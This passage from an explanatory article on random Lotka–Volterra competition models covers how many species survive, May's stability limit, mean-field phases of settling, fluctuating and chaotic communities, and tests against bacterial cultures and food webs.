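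They checked this for pools of 5, 15 and 30 species, using 200,000 random pools at each setting. The arrangement of links made no difference. *The problem of the random zoo*, a plain-language account of the result, compares it to opening all the cages in a large zoo and counting the species a few decades later.

The figure of one half says little about competition, though. Half of the species in such a pool have negative growth rates and would die out alone, and exactly the same distribution would result if the species ignored each other. Miller et al. (2024), in *Coexistence of many species under a random competition-colonization trade-off*, also find that half of any pool survives, in a model where better competitors are worse colonizers. For ordinary competitors the fraction can be almost anything. Suppose every pair has the same coefficient and the carrying capacities follow a normal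 distribution with a standard deviation of 15 per cent of their mean. Applied to the survivors, the earlier condition for equal competitors gives roughly these numbers for a pool of 100:

| Coefficient for every pair | Species remaining |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 2 or 3 |

For each setting of their model, Arthur, Nicholson and Wilkinson (*Models of Ecological Fitting*, 29 September 2026) simulated 1,000 random pools of up to 100 species. The average number of survivors was always below four, and no pool kept more than ten species. They conclude that starting with many species doesn't guarantee that many will remain.

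That conclusion follows from two assumptions in the paper's model. All species share a single carrying capacity, so one more individual of any species crowds all species equally, which amounts to a competition coefficient of 1 for every pair. The model also assumes that no species can grow without help from another. The paper presents the model as the opposite extreme to the standard equations, so it does not contradict the results above. The model fits the paper's motivating case badly, since at least 280 introduced species of vascular plants now grow on Ascension Island, where the British Admiralty introduced plants in large numbers in the nineteenth century.

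### How the survivors differ from the pool

The species that disappear are mostly those with low carrying capacities or unusually strong competitors. Bunin (2016), in *Interaction patterns and diversity in assembled ecological communities*, calculated how their loss changes the statistics of the interaction coefficients among the survivors. He started with a random pool in which each coefficient was independent of all the others, except possibly the one for the reverse effect between the same two species. To find the survivors' statistics, he added one or two new species to a large community and calculated how their coefficients are distributed, given that they persist.

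The survivors compete less with each other than species in the pool do on average. For a pool of 100 species with equal carrying capacities, a mean coefficient of 0.04, σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0, his formula gives a mean of about 0.035 among the survivors. The difference is a twentieth of σ, so it would be hard to see in a histogram of the coefficients. But summed over a survivor's 67 rivals, it comes to about 0.35, while the sum of 67 random coefficients has a standard deviation of only about 0.8. This probably explains why Marcelo Serván, who pruned a pool of 1,000 species to 472, saw no change in the distribution of the coefficients, although the survivors' growth rates were clearly higher.

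Weaker average competition doesn't explain why the survivors coexist, however. Bunin replaced the survivors' matrix with random matrices of the same size. When he drew the coefficients from the original pool's distribution, some species died out. Drawing them from the survivors' own distribution hardly helped, because a lower mean raises all populations together and leaves the differences between species unchanged. Adding the correlations he had found between coefficients in the same row or column helped in some cases.

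Almost all species persisted only when he also matched the coefficients to the populations. Two abundant survivors compete less with each other than the average pair does. Abundant rivals contribute the most to the total competition a species faces, so a species is most likely to persist if its coefficients with them happen to be small. It can tolerate a large coefficient with a rare rival.

This selection also makes a community harder to enter. In 1990, Ted Case simulated communities of Lotka–Volterra competitors that differed in their number of species and average competition coefficient, then introduced newcomers with coefficients from the same distribution as the residents'. Newcomers failed more often when there were more residents and when competition was stronger. In a rough calculation of selection's effect, a community has ten equally common residents, and a newcomer with the same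 carrying capacity has coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the residents' effects on each other average 0.5, the newcomer can invade about 71 per cent of the time. If selection has lowered that average to 0.4, the residents are more abundant but their expected effect on the newcomer still averages 0.5, so its chance falls to about 33 per cent.

Case also found that such communities can repel a superior competitor that arrives in small numbers, an effect he described as an activation barrier. If species 3 in the trio affected each of the others with a coefficient of 1.2 instead of 0.2, it would beat either of them alone from any starting numbers. But when rare, it would still face a load of 1.09 from the two together and could not invade. If species 3 were established first, neither of the others could invade. So whether an invasion fails may depend more on the residents as a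 group, and on which species came first, than on the invader's competitive ability.

### What selection does to May's argument

Large random sets of strongly interacting species almost never coexist, but a natural community is what remains of a larger pool after some species die out. Serván and colleagues compare this to tossing coins: getting fifty heads in fifty tosses is practically impossible, but anyone can get about fifty heads by tossing a hundred coins and removing the tails.

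Bunin's equations, with his σ converted, give the following numbers for a pool of 100 competitors with equal carrying capacities and ρ = 0. The last column is the quantity, calculated for the survivors, that must be below 1 to satisfy May's criterion.

| σ | Species remaining | σ × √(species remaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96 | 0.49 |
| 0.07 | 85 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 68 | 0.82 |
| 0.14 | 50 | 0.99 |

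At σ = 0.07, the 100 species have almost no chance of all coexisting, yet 85 remain. At σ = 0.10, the full pool is at May's limit, and the 68 survivors are comfortably below it. But redrawing the coefficients of those 68 species at random from the same distribution would leave only about 53.

Treating the survivors' interaction matrix as random works fairly well for predicting stability. Selection barely changes the variance of the coefficients, so May's formula is still roughly right if S is the number of survivors rather than the size of the pool. The same assumption fails badly for predicting feasibility, since the survivors' populations are positive only because of how their coefficients are related.

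May's limit therefore still caps the number of species in an assembled community. With σ = 0.10, the maximum is 100 species, which is how many survive from a pool of 200. A larger pool no longer has a single stable end state.

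## Recognising communities that never settle

Two Lotka–Volterra competitors always end at an equilibrium, though one may go extinct. With three or more species, the populations can keep changing for ever. In a pool of hundreds, this is common once the interaction coefficients vary enough between pairs of species.

### Three competitors in a circle

Go back to the three species in which 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3. Each had K = 1,000 and r = 0.5 per year. The winner of each pair affected the loser with a coefficient of 1.3, the loser affected the winner with 0.4, and all three settled at 370. In 1975 May and Leonard worked out what such a circle can do. Call the loser's effect a (below 1) and the winner's effect b (above 1). The equilibrium with all three species has K/(1 + a + b) of each, and an imbalance between them grows at the rate

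r((a + b)/2 − 1)/(1 + a + b)

If a + b is below 2, this rate is negative and the three species settle. If the sum is exactly 2, their populations cycle regularly. If it is above 2, the cycles widen and each one takes longer than the last.

If the loser's effect rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the two effects sum to 2.1 and the equilibrium is 323 of each species. After a small disturbance, the populations oscillate around this equilibrium about once every 90 years, and the oscillations roughly double in size each time. Eventually one species at a time holds nearly the whole habitat. While species 1 dominates, species 2 grows from rarity at 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10 per year, and species 3 declines at 0.5 × (1.3 − 1) = 0.15 per year. Species 2 dominates next, until species 3 recovers and replaces it. Because species 3 declines at 0.15 per year but recovers at 0.10, each period of dominance lasts 1.5 times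 as long as the one before.

In a real habitat, this cycle would soon stop. Once one species stays dominant for 46 years, the declining species falls from 1,000 individuals to fewer than one. If species 3 dies out while species 1 is dominant, species 2 takes over and no remaining species can displace it. Raising the carrying capacity from a thousand to a million delays the end of the cycle by only about two periods of dominance.

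Immigration prevents this by keeping the declining species from becoming too rare. If one individual of each species arrives every year, the periods of dominance stop lengthening and the cycle becomes regular. With more than about three arrivals a year, the oscillations die out and the populations of all three species stay near 330.

### Chaos with four competitors

In a chaotic community, unlike a cyclic one, the fluctuations never repeat, and a tiny difference in the starting numbers grows until one run no longer predicts the other. The mathematician Morris Hirsch showed in the 1980s that the long-run behaviour of S competitors takes place on a surface with S − 1 dimensions. Chaos in continuous time needs at least three dimensions, so three competitors can't produce it.

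Stephen Smale had already shown in 1976 that equations for competitors can produce any behaviour that fits on such a surface, so competition alone doesn't guarantee order when there are many species. But Smale allowed any growth function that falls as rivals increase, while the Lotka–Volterra model allows only linear ones. His result therefore doesn't show how often that model produces irregular dynamics.

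Vano and colleagues looked for chaos in the model directly, with a computer search reported in *Chaos in low-dimensional Lotka–Volterra models of competition* (2006). This is their best-known example, with every K equal to 1:

| | from species 1 | from species 2 | from species 3 | from species 4 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on species 1 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 0 | 1 |
| on species 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
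| on species 3 | 2.33 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.53 |
| on species 4 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.27 |

The equilibrium is feasible, with populations of 0.30, 0.46, 0.13 and 0.36, but two of its eigenvalues have a positive real part of about 0.04. The populations wander around it without returning to it. A small difference between two runs doubles about every 34 units of time, whereas species 1 doubles in 0.7 when rare and alone. Vano and colleagues found chaos only in a narrow range of coefficients, so four competitors picked at random will rarely be chaotic, although small changes to the coefficients they found did not destroy the chaos.

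### One species against the average of the rest

Following every species in a large random pool is impractical, so dynamic mean-field theory follows one representative species and replaces all the others with their combined effect on it. Bunin (2017) applied this kind of reasoning to Lotka–Volterra communities, as did Galla (2018) in *Dynamically evolved community size and stability of random Lotka-Volterra ecosystems*. The idea comes from physics, and Galla (2024), in *Generating-functional analysis of random Lotka–Volterra systems*, introduces it with the example of a magnet. One replaces an atom's neighbours with an average pull, then requires that the average behaviour of atoms under that pull match the behaviour assumed in calculating it.

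In a community of 100 species with K = 1,000, a mean coefficient of 0.04, σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0, the load on each species is a sum over about 100 rivals, so the loads across species follow a bell curve. With these values fixed, the curve depends only on the average population and the root-mean-square population (the square root of the average squared population), counting extinct species as zero.

Suppose the average abundance over the whole pool is 213 and the root-mean-square abundance is 315. The average load is then 0.04 × 100 × 213, or about 852, and its standard deviation is 0.1 × √100 × 315 = 315. A species whose load is below 1,000 settles at an abundance of 1,000 minus its load, and the others die out. That leaves 68 survivors, with an average of 213 over the whole pool and a root-mean-square of 315, which matches the guess. Guessing 300 and 400 instead gives an average load of 1,200.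 Only 31 species then survive, and the pool average is 79 rather than 300, so that guess is inconsistent.

The bell curve needs some justification because rivals' populations depend on each other. *Les Houches lectures on Theoretical Ecology* (2025) justifies it by adding one new species to an existing community. The residents' populations before it arrives can't depend on its coefficients, so the load on it is a sum of many independent terms. The newcomer then changes the residents' populations slightly, and part of this effect feeds back to the newcomer. When ρ is 0, this feedback cancels out on average. Otherwise, the theory needs an extra term for it.

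If the populations keep fluctuating, so does the load, and the representative species is subject to a kind of noise. The guess must then include how strongly a population's size at one time correlates with its size later, and the species' response to the noise must reproduce that correlation. All of this noise comes from the other species, because nothing in the original equations is random once the coefficients are fixed.

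### Where a large pool stops settling

*Numerical implementation of dynamical mean field theory for disordered systems* (2019) contains simulations of 100 species with a mean coefficient of 0.04 and a tiny inflow of immigrants. Only the spread differs between them:

- At σ = 0.1, every population settles at a single stable equilibrium.
- At σ = 0.2, the populations keep fluctuating. At times they seem to be approaching an equilibrium, then they leave it again.
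- At σ = 0.4, the populations grow without limit.

The last case is a defect of the model. With a spread ten times the mean, 46 per cent of the coefficients are negative, and groups of species help each other more than they limit themselves. A real population would stop growing when it ran out of some resource, and a stronger form of self-limitation in the equations would also stop the growth.

These are the three phases of the random Lotka–Volterra model. The middle one also includes pools with many stable equilibria, where the starting numbers decide which one the populations reach. The boundary between a single equilibrium and this middle phase is at

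σ√S = √2/(1 + ρ)

Average competition doesn't appear in it. The boundary of unbounded growth does depend on the average, and it has no simple formula.

Galla found the first boundary by calculating how the representative species responds to small disturbances. Suppose ρ = 0, a fraction φ of the pool survives, and every species' carrying capacity changes by a small random amount. The variance of the resulting population changes, averaged over the pool, is φ/(1 − φσ²S) times the variance of the capacity changes. Each surviving species passes its change on to the others, which pass it on again, and every round multiplies the variance by φσ²S. For a pool of 100 species, the ratio of the two variances is about 2 at σ = 0.10, 7 at σ = 0.13 and 50 at σ = 0.14. It becomes infinite at the boundary, where φσ²S reaches 1.

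At that point φ is exactly one half, because the average load has risen to equal the carrying capacity and half of a bell curve lies below its average. Putting φ = ½ into φσ²S = 1 gives σ√S = √2. Since φS is the number of survivors, the condition can also be written as σ√(survivors) = 1, which is May's limit applied to the species that remain. The pool therefore loses its single equilibrium when half its species have gone extinct and the survivors are at May's limit. This is why the 50 survivors at σ = 0.14 in the previous section gave σ√(survivors) = 0.99.

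So there are three thresholds for a pool of 100 competitors with equal carrying capacities, ρ = 0 and C = 1:

| σ | Formula | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.033 | 1/√(2S ln S) | Some of the 100 species usually die out |
| 0.10 | 1/√S | An equilibrium with all 100 species would be unstable, if one existed |
| about 0.14 | √(2/S) | The survivors no longer have a single stable equilibrium |

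Between 0.033 and 0.14, the pool loses species and then settles at the same equilibrium whatever the starting numbers. Its behaviour doesn't visibly change at 0.10, because only 68 species are left by then. The first threshold is gradual in a pool of this size, and chance slightly blurs the third as well.

The last threshold falls to 0.07 when ρ is 1 and rises to 0.28 when ρ is −0.5. It disappears when ρ is −1, where Galla's theory predicts a stable equilibrium at any spread. That stability may offer small populations little protection against extinction. Larroya and Galla (2022), in *Demographic noise in complex ecological communities*, simulated individual births and deaths and found that more varied interactions generally make species less likely to die out by chance. The exception was communities made up entirely of predators and prey, which were particularly vulnerable.

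### Many equilibria or endless fluctuation

Beyond the boundary, a community's behaviour depends on whether its interactions are reciprocal. If the coefficients are symmetric, MacArthur's function V keeps falling, so the populations settle at one of many equilibria and can't cycle or become chaotic. Garcia Lorenzana and Altieri (2021), in *Well-mixed Lotka-Volterra model with random strongly competitive interactions*, confirmed that this also holds for strong competition. When they added random births and deaths, however, the strongly competing community again had a single stable state, meaning that its statistics no longer depended on where it started.

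Without symmetry, the populations can fluctuate indefinitely if something prevents extinctions. The number of possible equilibria grows exponentially with the size of the pool, but an equilibrium isn't a useful prediction if the populations keep leaving it. The static mean-field calculation also no longer works as a forecast in this phase. According to *Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model* (2026), it still correctly describes the equilibria with one particular number of species, but there are others. The survivor counts from the previous section therefore shouldn't be extended past σ = 0.14.

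The boundary doesn't depend on growth being continuous. *The disordered logistic map* (Baron and Galla, 2026) studies many populations that change in discrete steps and interact at random. Their equilibrium can also become unstable when φσ²S = 1, and chaos follows. The paper suggests that chaos may be more likely than regular motion in large systems with varied parts. In its model, interactions average zero and populations stay within a fixed range, so I consider the result a reason to look for chaos in real communities but not much evidence of it.

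### Immigration and chaotic turnover

In an isolated community, fluctuations tend to die out because they drive some populations down to a few individuals, and those species go extinct. The remaining species then have fewer fluctuating rivals, so the fluctuations weaken, and this continues until the community can settle. Lechón-Alonso and colleagues saw the same in their isolated pool of 50 competitors.

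*Can endogenous fluctuations persist in high-diversity ecosystems?* (Roy, Barbier and colleagues, 2019) compared one isolated habitat with eight linked ones. Each simulation started with 250 species, and one pair in eight interacted. The interaction coefficients had a mean of 0.3 and a spread of 0.45, roughly twice the boundary value. In the single habitat, species died out until the rest reached a stable equilibrium. In the eight habitats, a small fraction of each population migrated, and the coefficients differed slightly between habitats (with a correlation of 0.95). Some species died out at first, but then the losses almost stopped. The populations were still fluctuating after 100,000 units of time, where one unit is the inverse of the growth rate, or two years if r is 0.5 per year.

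A species disappears for good only if it vanishes from every linked habitat, because a habitat where it is doing well can restock the others. If a species takes about 100 typical fluctuation times to die out in one habitat, and the eight habitats fluctuate independently, it takes something like 100^8, or 10^16, fluctuation times to die out in all of them. Roy and colleagues also found that most species had particular habitats that supplied migrants to the others over long periods, even though the species' numbers there varied by orders of magnitude.

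Migration between habitats no longer protects species from extinction if it is so strong, or conditions are so similar, that populations in all the habitats rise and fall together. Differences of a few per cent in the coefficients between habitats were enough to avoid this. Two habitats could sustain fluctuations, whereas a single well-mixed habitat would need unrealistically large populations and numbers of species. The main simulations treated a species as extinct only when it fell below 10⁻¹⁵ of its carrying capacity, which may be realistic for bacteria but not for antelopes. Raising this threshold reduced the number of surviving species, but the number stayed high until the threshold corresponded to a carrying capacity of only 10 to 100 individuals.

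In *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species in a strongly interacting model community*, Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2024) replaced the other habitats with a small, constant flow of immigrants. They simulated 500 species with a mean coefficient of 0.5 and σ = 0.3, almost five times the boundary value. At any moment, about nine species made up 90 per cent of all individuals. This dominant group changed over about 30 time units, or 60 years at r = 0.5. A species growing alone takes roughly as long to rise from the immigration level to its carrying capacity.

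The group of common species often came close to the equilibrium it would have reached without the rare species. Then a rare species that could grow against that particular group invaded and broke it up. Every species was usually rare and sometimes common, and no group came back in nearly the same form. With 500 species, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible groups of nine.

A single survey of such a community would be misleading. It would show nine apparently successful species and many failures, but decades later most of the nine would be among the failures. The species pool persists partly because the model assumes that immigration never stops. Without immigration, populations in a well-mixed community fall to deeper and deeper lows and the community changes more and more slowly, much like the three species in a circle.

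The mean-field theory is less justified here too, because with nine dominant species the load on any one species is a sum of a few large terms rather than many small ones. Mallmin and colleagues nevertheless reproduced the booms and busts using an equation for a single species under correlated noise, after estimating the noise from simulated time series.

Persistent fluctuation also occurs in models that include resources. In *Dynamical persistence in high-diversity resource-consumer communities*, Dalmedigos and Bunin (2020) let species arrive from a pool and compete for resources. The community settles if fewer species than resources persist, but if more persist, the competitive exclusion principle rules out an ordinary stable equilibrium. Some models then predict an equilibrium that is only just stable, but the paper shows that in diverse communities, small changes to the equations replace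 this equilibrium with endless fluctuation.

### When each species has few rivals

If only a share C of species pairs interact, the usual correction replaces S with SC in the boundary formula. This works when each species still has many competitors. When each has only a few, the community can lose its single equilibrium even if all the interaction coefficients are identical.

In a ring with an even number of species, each with K = 1,000 and competing only with its two neighbours at a coefficient of 0.6, there is a feasible equilibrium with about 455 of each species. But if every second species becomes slightly more abundant, it suppresses its neighbours, which then compete with it less. The ring can end with every second species at 1,000 and the others excluded, because each of the others faces a competitive load of 1,200, which exceeds its K. Either half can win, depending on the starting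 numbers. If all the species competed with each other at 0.6, they would return to equal numbers, because the species that gained would also suppress each other.

Tarabolo, Dall'Asta and Mulet (2025), in *Sparse Interactions Reshape Stability in Random Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, studied large random networks in which each species has k rivals and all the coefficients equal α. The equal equilibrium becomes unstable when

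α > 1/(2√(k − 1))

The limit is 0.5 for two rivals, as in the ring, 0.35 for three and 0.17 for ten. In these sparse communities, the equilibrium with every species present is still feasible when it becomes unstable, whereas in large, densely connected random pools it stops being feasible first. A positive solution is therefore weaker evidence of stability in a sparse community than in a dense one.

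When the coefficients also varied, variation and sparseness strengthened each other's destabilising effects. The single equilibrium failed at a smaller spread of coefficients than the formula for dense communities predicts, and the stable region was much smaller with three rivals than with ten. In sparse networks with strong enough average competition, even communities with ρ = −1 had multiple equilibria, which the dense theory rules out. The calculation locates the boundary of the stable region well but doesn't apply beyond it, because it assumes a single equilibrium.

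Fluctuations in sparse communities can also be local. *Local and extensive fluctuations in sparsely-interacting ecological communities* (2023) describes a phase in which one community may settle completely while, in another with the same statistics, a small group of species keeps fluctuating around a short loop of interactions. The fluctuations extend only a finite distance from the loop, so most species are unaffected. The average and spread of the interaction coefficients therefore don't determine whether such a community settles, and one has to look for the loops themselves, such as three species that outcompete each other in a cycle.

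## Comparing the predictions with bacterial cultures and food webs

Most direct tests of these predictions use bacteria, because a researcher can assemble dozens of communities from chosen species and follow each one for many generations in two weeks. For larger organisms, the evidence comes from communities that already exist. The predictions have mostly held for bacterial cultures but mostly failed for food webs, although the theory explains part of the difference.

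### Strengthening competition with food

In the Lotka–Volterra model, doubling every carrying capacity doubles every equilibrium population, so giving all species more nutrients should not cause extinctions, but in bacterial cultures it does. Ratzke, Barrere and Gore (2020), in *Strength of species interactions determines biodiversity and stability in microbial communities*, found that well-fed bacteria change the chemistry of their surroundings enough to harm each other. These stronger interactions excluded more species and made the communities less stable. In the model's terms, the extra nutrients changed the competition coefficients as well as the carrying capacities. The model can't predict the change in the coefficients because they are inputs.

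Experimenters can use the effect to strengthen competition throughout a community without measuring the coefficients. Hu, Amor and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms*, using 48 species, half from forest soil in Massachusetts and half from the intestines of a small worm. Their communities ranged from two species to all 48, according to MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?* They used three media: a dilute broth, the same broth with 5 grams of glucose and 4 grams of urea per litre, and one with four times as much of both. Every day they diluted each culture thirtyfold into fresh medium, allowing about five doublings, and added a few cells of every species in the pool. They tracked total biomass from the cultures' cloudiness and sequenced DNA to identify the surviving species.

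In bacterial cultures with few species and little food, every species persisted and the populations settled at stable levels. As the number of species or the amount of food increased, some species died out and the rest still stabilized. With further increases, the populations kept fluctuating. The theory predicts this sequence. Among communities assembled under the same conditions, those that fluctuated also tended to keep more species.

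The group's later simulations allow a rough comparison with the thresholds from earlier sections. They draw each coefficient evenly between zero and twice the average, so a higher average also means more variation (σ is 0.58 times the average). With an average coefficient of m, a species limits itself by only 1 − m more than a typical rival does, so the thresholds apply to σ/(1 − m):

| Species in pool | Average coefficient at which extinctions begin | Average coefficient at which the single equilibrium fails |
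|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

At an average competition coefficient of 0.3, a pool of 12 species should lose one or two and settle, while a pool of 48 may never settle. These numbers are approximate because the formulas assume very large pools. Since the experiment controls glucose concentration rather than the competition coefficients themselves, it tests the order of the phases better than where they begin.

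Cultures with few species can also fluctuate. *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* (2025) reports that two types of *E. coli* fluctuated chaotically when repeatedly transferred to fresh medium. Two Lotka–Volterra competitors always reach an equilibrium, but the way these two types fed changed with every transfer, which fixed coefficients can't represent. The transfers probably don't explain the whole pattern in the 48-species experiment, because all of its cultures went through the same daily cycle and those with small species pools in dilute broth still settled.

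### The same phases from a model of acidity

Hu and colleagues also checked whether a quite different model would produce the same phases. In *Theoretical alternatives to the Lotka-Volterra model* (2023), they adapted earlier work by Ratzke and colleagues in which species affect each other only through the acidity of the medium. Each species grows best at its own pH, which they drew at random between 4.5 and 9.5, and tolerates only a limited range around it. As it grows, it raises or lowers the pH by a random amount, while dilution pulls the pH back towards 7. Widening the range of those random amounts strengthens the interactions.

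This model has no competition coefficients, and its species interact only through the pH. Adding species or strengthening the interactions still took it from full coexistence to extinctions and then to fluctuations. This order of phases is therefore not specific to the Lotka–Volterra equations. It seems to be common in models with many species, but it isn't inevitable, because a predator and its prey can fluctuate forever without either going extinct.

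Hu and colleagues still preferred the Lotka–Volterra model for their cultures. If acidity were driving the fluctuations, pH should have varied in step with biomass and species composition, but its correlation with them was only 0.54, while biomass and composition tracked each other closely. For large species pools with strong interactions, the acidity model also often predicted that nearly all species would die, which never happened in the cultures. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the acidity model than it seems, because the team had already removed any species that couldn't survive alone in all three media.

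The two models differ most tellingly in how diversity relates to fluctuations. In the cultures, communities with more surviving species fluctuated more. The Lotka–Volterra simulations reproduced this relationship, but the acidity model produced the opposite one. Hu and colleagues accept that another acidity model, or a mixture of acidity and direct interactions, might match the cultures equally well.

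### Which communities a newcomer can enter

Ecologists have long argued that diverse communities resist invaders because they leave few resources unused, and Case's simulations supported this view. Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025), in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, tested it with 80 kinds of bacteria. They let each community assemble for six days, added a species from outside its pool, and continued the experiment for six more days. An invasion counted as successful if the added species made up more than 0.08 per cent of the community on the last day.

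| Medium | Species in pool | Community before the invasion | Invasions attempted | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rich | 20 | settled | 60 | 2% |
| rich | 20 | fluctuating | 61 | 13% |
| dilute | 20 | settled | 39 | 56% |
| dilute | 12 | settled | 34 | 85% |

In the rich medium, eight of the 17 communities fluctuated, and these had about twice as many species as the settled ones. The fluctuating communities were also easier to invade, so newcomers succeeded more often in diverse communities. They succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts against communities of six to nine species and in 3 per cent against communities of two to five. Hu and colleagues suggest that fluctuations keep opening temporary niches that a newcomer can use. However, only nine invasions succeeded in the rich medium, and only one of those was in a settled community, so one more success there would have cut the eightfold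 difference between fluctuating and settled communities to fourfold. The team's Lotka–Volterra simulations gave the same pattern with far more runs.

The last two rows of the table support the old claim that more diverse communities resist invasion better, since communities drawn from the larger species pool were harder to invade. Whether a more diverse community resists invaders better therefore depends on why it is more diverse. It resists them better if it drew on a larger species pool, and less well if its species compete more weakly or its populations keep fluctuating.

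In all these conditions, the share of the original pool that had survived was a better predictor of invaders' success rate, with a correlation of 0.77. Mean-field theory suggests that this is because a newcomer whose coefficients come from the same distribution has, in the simplest case, the same chance of surviving as a species in the original pool. If 68 species out of 100 survive, about 68 per cent of newcomers should succeed. Hu and colleagues propose estimating the surviving share in nature by dividing the number of species at a site by the number in the surrounding region.

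In the rich medium, invaders did worse than this rule predicts, so the species that were there first had an advantage. In the simulations, this advantage appeared when a community had several stable states or cycled regularly. It was absent in chaotic communities, whose long-run behaviour doesn't depend on how they started.

Successful invasions altered communities more in the rich medium, where total biomass changed 2.9-fold on average, compared with 1.15-fold in the dilute broth. Hu and colleagues measured the change in composition by comparing each invaded community with an uninvaded control and calculating the share of species found in only one of the two. This share was 53 per cent in the rich medium and 39 per cent in the dilute broth, a difference of 14 percentage points (confidence interval 2 to 26).

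A species' growth rate when alone did not predict its success as an invader. The fastest grower succeeded in two of 37 attempts, while a *Pseudomonas* with ordinary growth succeeded in 16 of 35. This fits the model, in which a newcomer's intrinsic growth rate doesn't determine whether it can invade.

### Predicting a community from its pairs

Measuring every coefficient in a community takes a lot of work, but growing species in pairs and recording which survive is fairly easy. In *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017) proposed that a species survives in a larger group if it coexists in pairs with all the other survivors, and dies out if any survivor excludes it in a pair. They tested this rule on eight soil bacteria. In competitions among three species, about 90 per cent of its predictions about whether a species would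 survive were correct. To predict as accurately with seven or eight species, they also had to use the results of the three-species competitions.

In *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*, Chang and colleagues (2023) took 12 laboratory communities whose members already coexisted stably and competed those members in pairs under identical conditions. The most common outcome was that one species excluded the other, so Friedman's rule would have predicted that many of these communities could not exist.

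The two experiments began with different kinds of species. Friedman and colleagues picked theirs from a collection and tested which would survive together. Many species that die out in such a mixture also lose in pairwise competition. Chang and colleagues studied only species that had survived together in a community, so every pair that failed to coexist counted against the rule.

Nor does their result contradict the Lotka–Volterra equations, which can produce the same pattern. Take three species with K = 1,000 and these coefficients:

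| | from species 1 | from species 2 | from species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on species 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| on species 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| on species 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

Species 1 excludes species 2 when they are alone together, because its competitive load of 1,200 exceeds the carrying capacity of species 2. Species 3 reduces species 1 and hardly affects species 2, so all three coexist at 508, 320 and 714 respectively. The averaged matrix passes the test for global stability, so the community reaches this equilibrium from any starting numbers. The six interaction coefficients correctly predict this coexistence, which would not be predicted from the winner of each pair alone.

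Chang and colleagues also found that exclusion followed a strict hierarchy, with no cycles in which each species beats the next, which is harder for the model to explain. If the top species excludes each of the others in pairs and the coefficients are fixed, it can also keep each of them from invading once it is alone in the habitat. The whole community could then persist only as an alternative stable state that depends on which species are present at the start. Otherwise, the species must be changing each other's coefficients, for example when one feeds on another's waste.

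We can't be sure those communities are like this, because it was unclear whether some of the pairs really coexisted. In 35 of 171 pairs, one species persisted at about 5 per cent of the total, but Chang and colleagues couldn't detect the advantage of being rare that stable coexistence requires. If those species were slowly dying out, exclusion was even more common than it appeared.

The equations can also explain why two species fail to coexist in a variable environment. Abreu, Andersen Woltz and colleagues (2020), in *Microbial communities display alternative stable states in a fluctuating environment*, grew *Pseudomonas putida* with *Pseudomonas veronii*. At low dilution rates *P. putida* drove out *P. veronii*, and at high rates the opposite happened. When the culture alternated between the two rates, only one species survived, and which one depended on their starting proportions.

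In the model, diluting a culture at rate d has the same effect as multiplying the carrying capacity of species i by 1 − d/rᵢ, which hurts slow growers most. Suppose a slow species with r = 1 competes with a fast one with r = 2, and both have the same carrying capacity before dilution. If the slow species affects the fast one with a coefficient of 2 and the fast species affects the slow one with a coefficient of 0.8, the slow species wins when d is below 0.33 and the fast one wins when d is above 0.67. Between those rates, neither can invade the other. Because per-capita growth depends linearly on the populations, only the average dilution rate matters for invasion, so a culture that spends equal time at 0.1 and 0.9 has the same invasion outcomes as one held at 0.5.

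### Complexity and stability in food webs

Unlike the species in these cultures, species in food webs eat each other and have lived together for a long time. In *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) analysed 116 food webs from the sea, fresh water and land, each with 6 to 54 species. All had models in Ecopath, a framework that fisheries managers use to record each species' biomass, diet and growth rate.

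They converted these records into Lotka–Volterra coefficients. For example, suppose a predator eats ten times its own weight a year, and half of that is one prey species with a biomass of 20 tonnes per square kilometre. Each tonne of predators per square kilometre then lowers the growth rate of that prey by 10 × 0.5/20, or 0.25 per year. If the predator turns a tenth of its food into new biomass, each tonne of prey per square kilometre raises the predator's growth rate by 0.025 per year. Multiplying each coefficient by the biomass of the species whose growth it affects gives the community matrix.

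Ecopath has no data on how strongly each species limits itself, so Jacquet and colleagues set the diagonal of the matrix to zero and found the largest real part among the eigenvalues, which is how much self-regulation the web would need to be stable. In a large random matrix, this value would be May's σ√(SC).

In the real webs, the number of species and the connectance explained essentially none of the variation in the self-regulation needed, and σ√(SC) explained 4 per cent. As σ√(SC) went from 0 to 200, the self-regulation needed rose by only about 1. It rose by about 66 when Jacquet and colleagues replaced the webs with fully random ones of the same size, connectance and variance.

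One reason could be that the ingredients of complexity offset each other, since σ tended to be lower in webs with more species and links, as May had suggested it should be. But σ√(SC) still varied widely from web to web, so something else had to be breaking the link with stability. To find it, they removed one feature of the real webs at a time, 1,000 times for each web:

| What they randomised | Share of the variation in stability that complexity explained |
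|---|---|
| nothing (the real webs) | 4% |
| which predator–prey pairs had the strong interactions | under 1% |
| who eats whom | under 1% |
| the link between a predator's effect on its prey and the reverse effect | 20% |
| the distribution of strengths, replaced by a bell curve | 65% |

Real food webs have many very weak interactions and a few strong ones, and this pattern contributed most to their stability. Allesina and Tang had found that mostly weak interactions made predator–prey communities less stable. Jacquet and colleagues attribute the difference to the small size of their webs, since the theory is exact only for very large matrices, where the shape of the distribution of interaction strengths stops affecting stability. In some of their webs, a group of two to five species produced the largest eigenvalue, so the statistics of the whole web were a poor guide to its stability. The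 theory does predict the effect of paired interactions, since a negative correlation between two species' effects on each other is stabilising.

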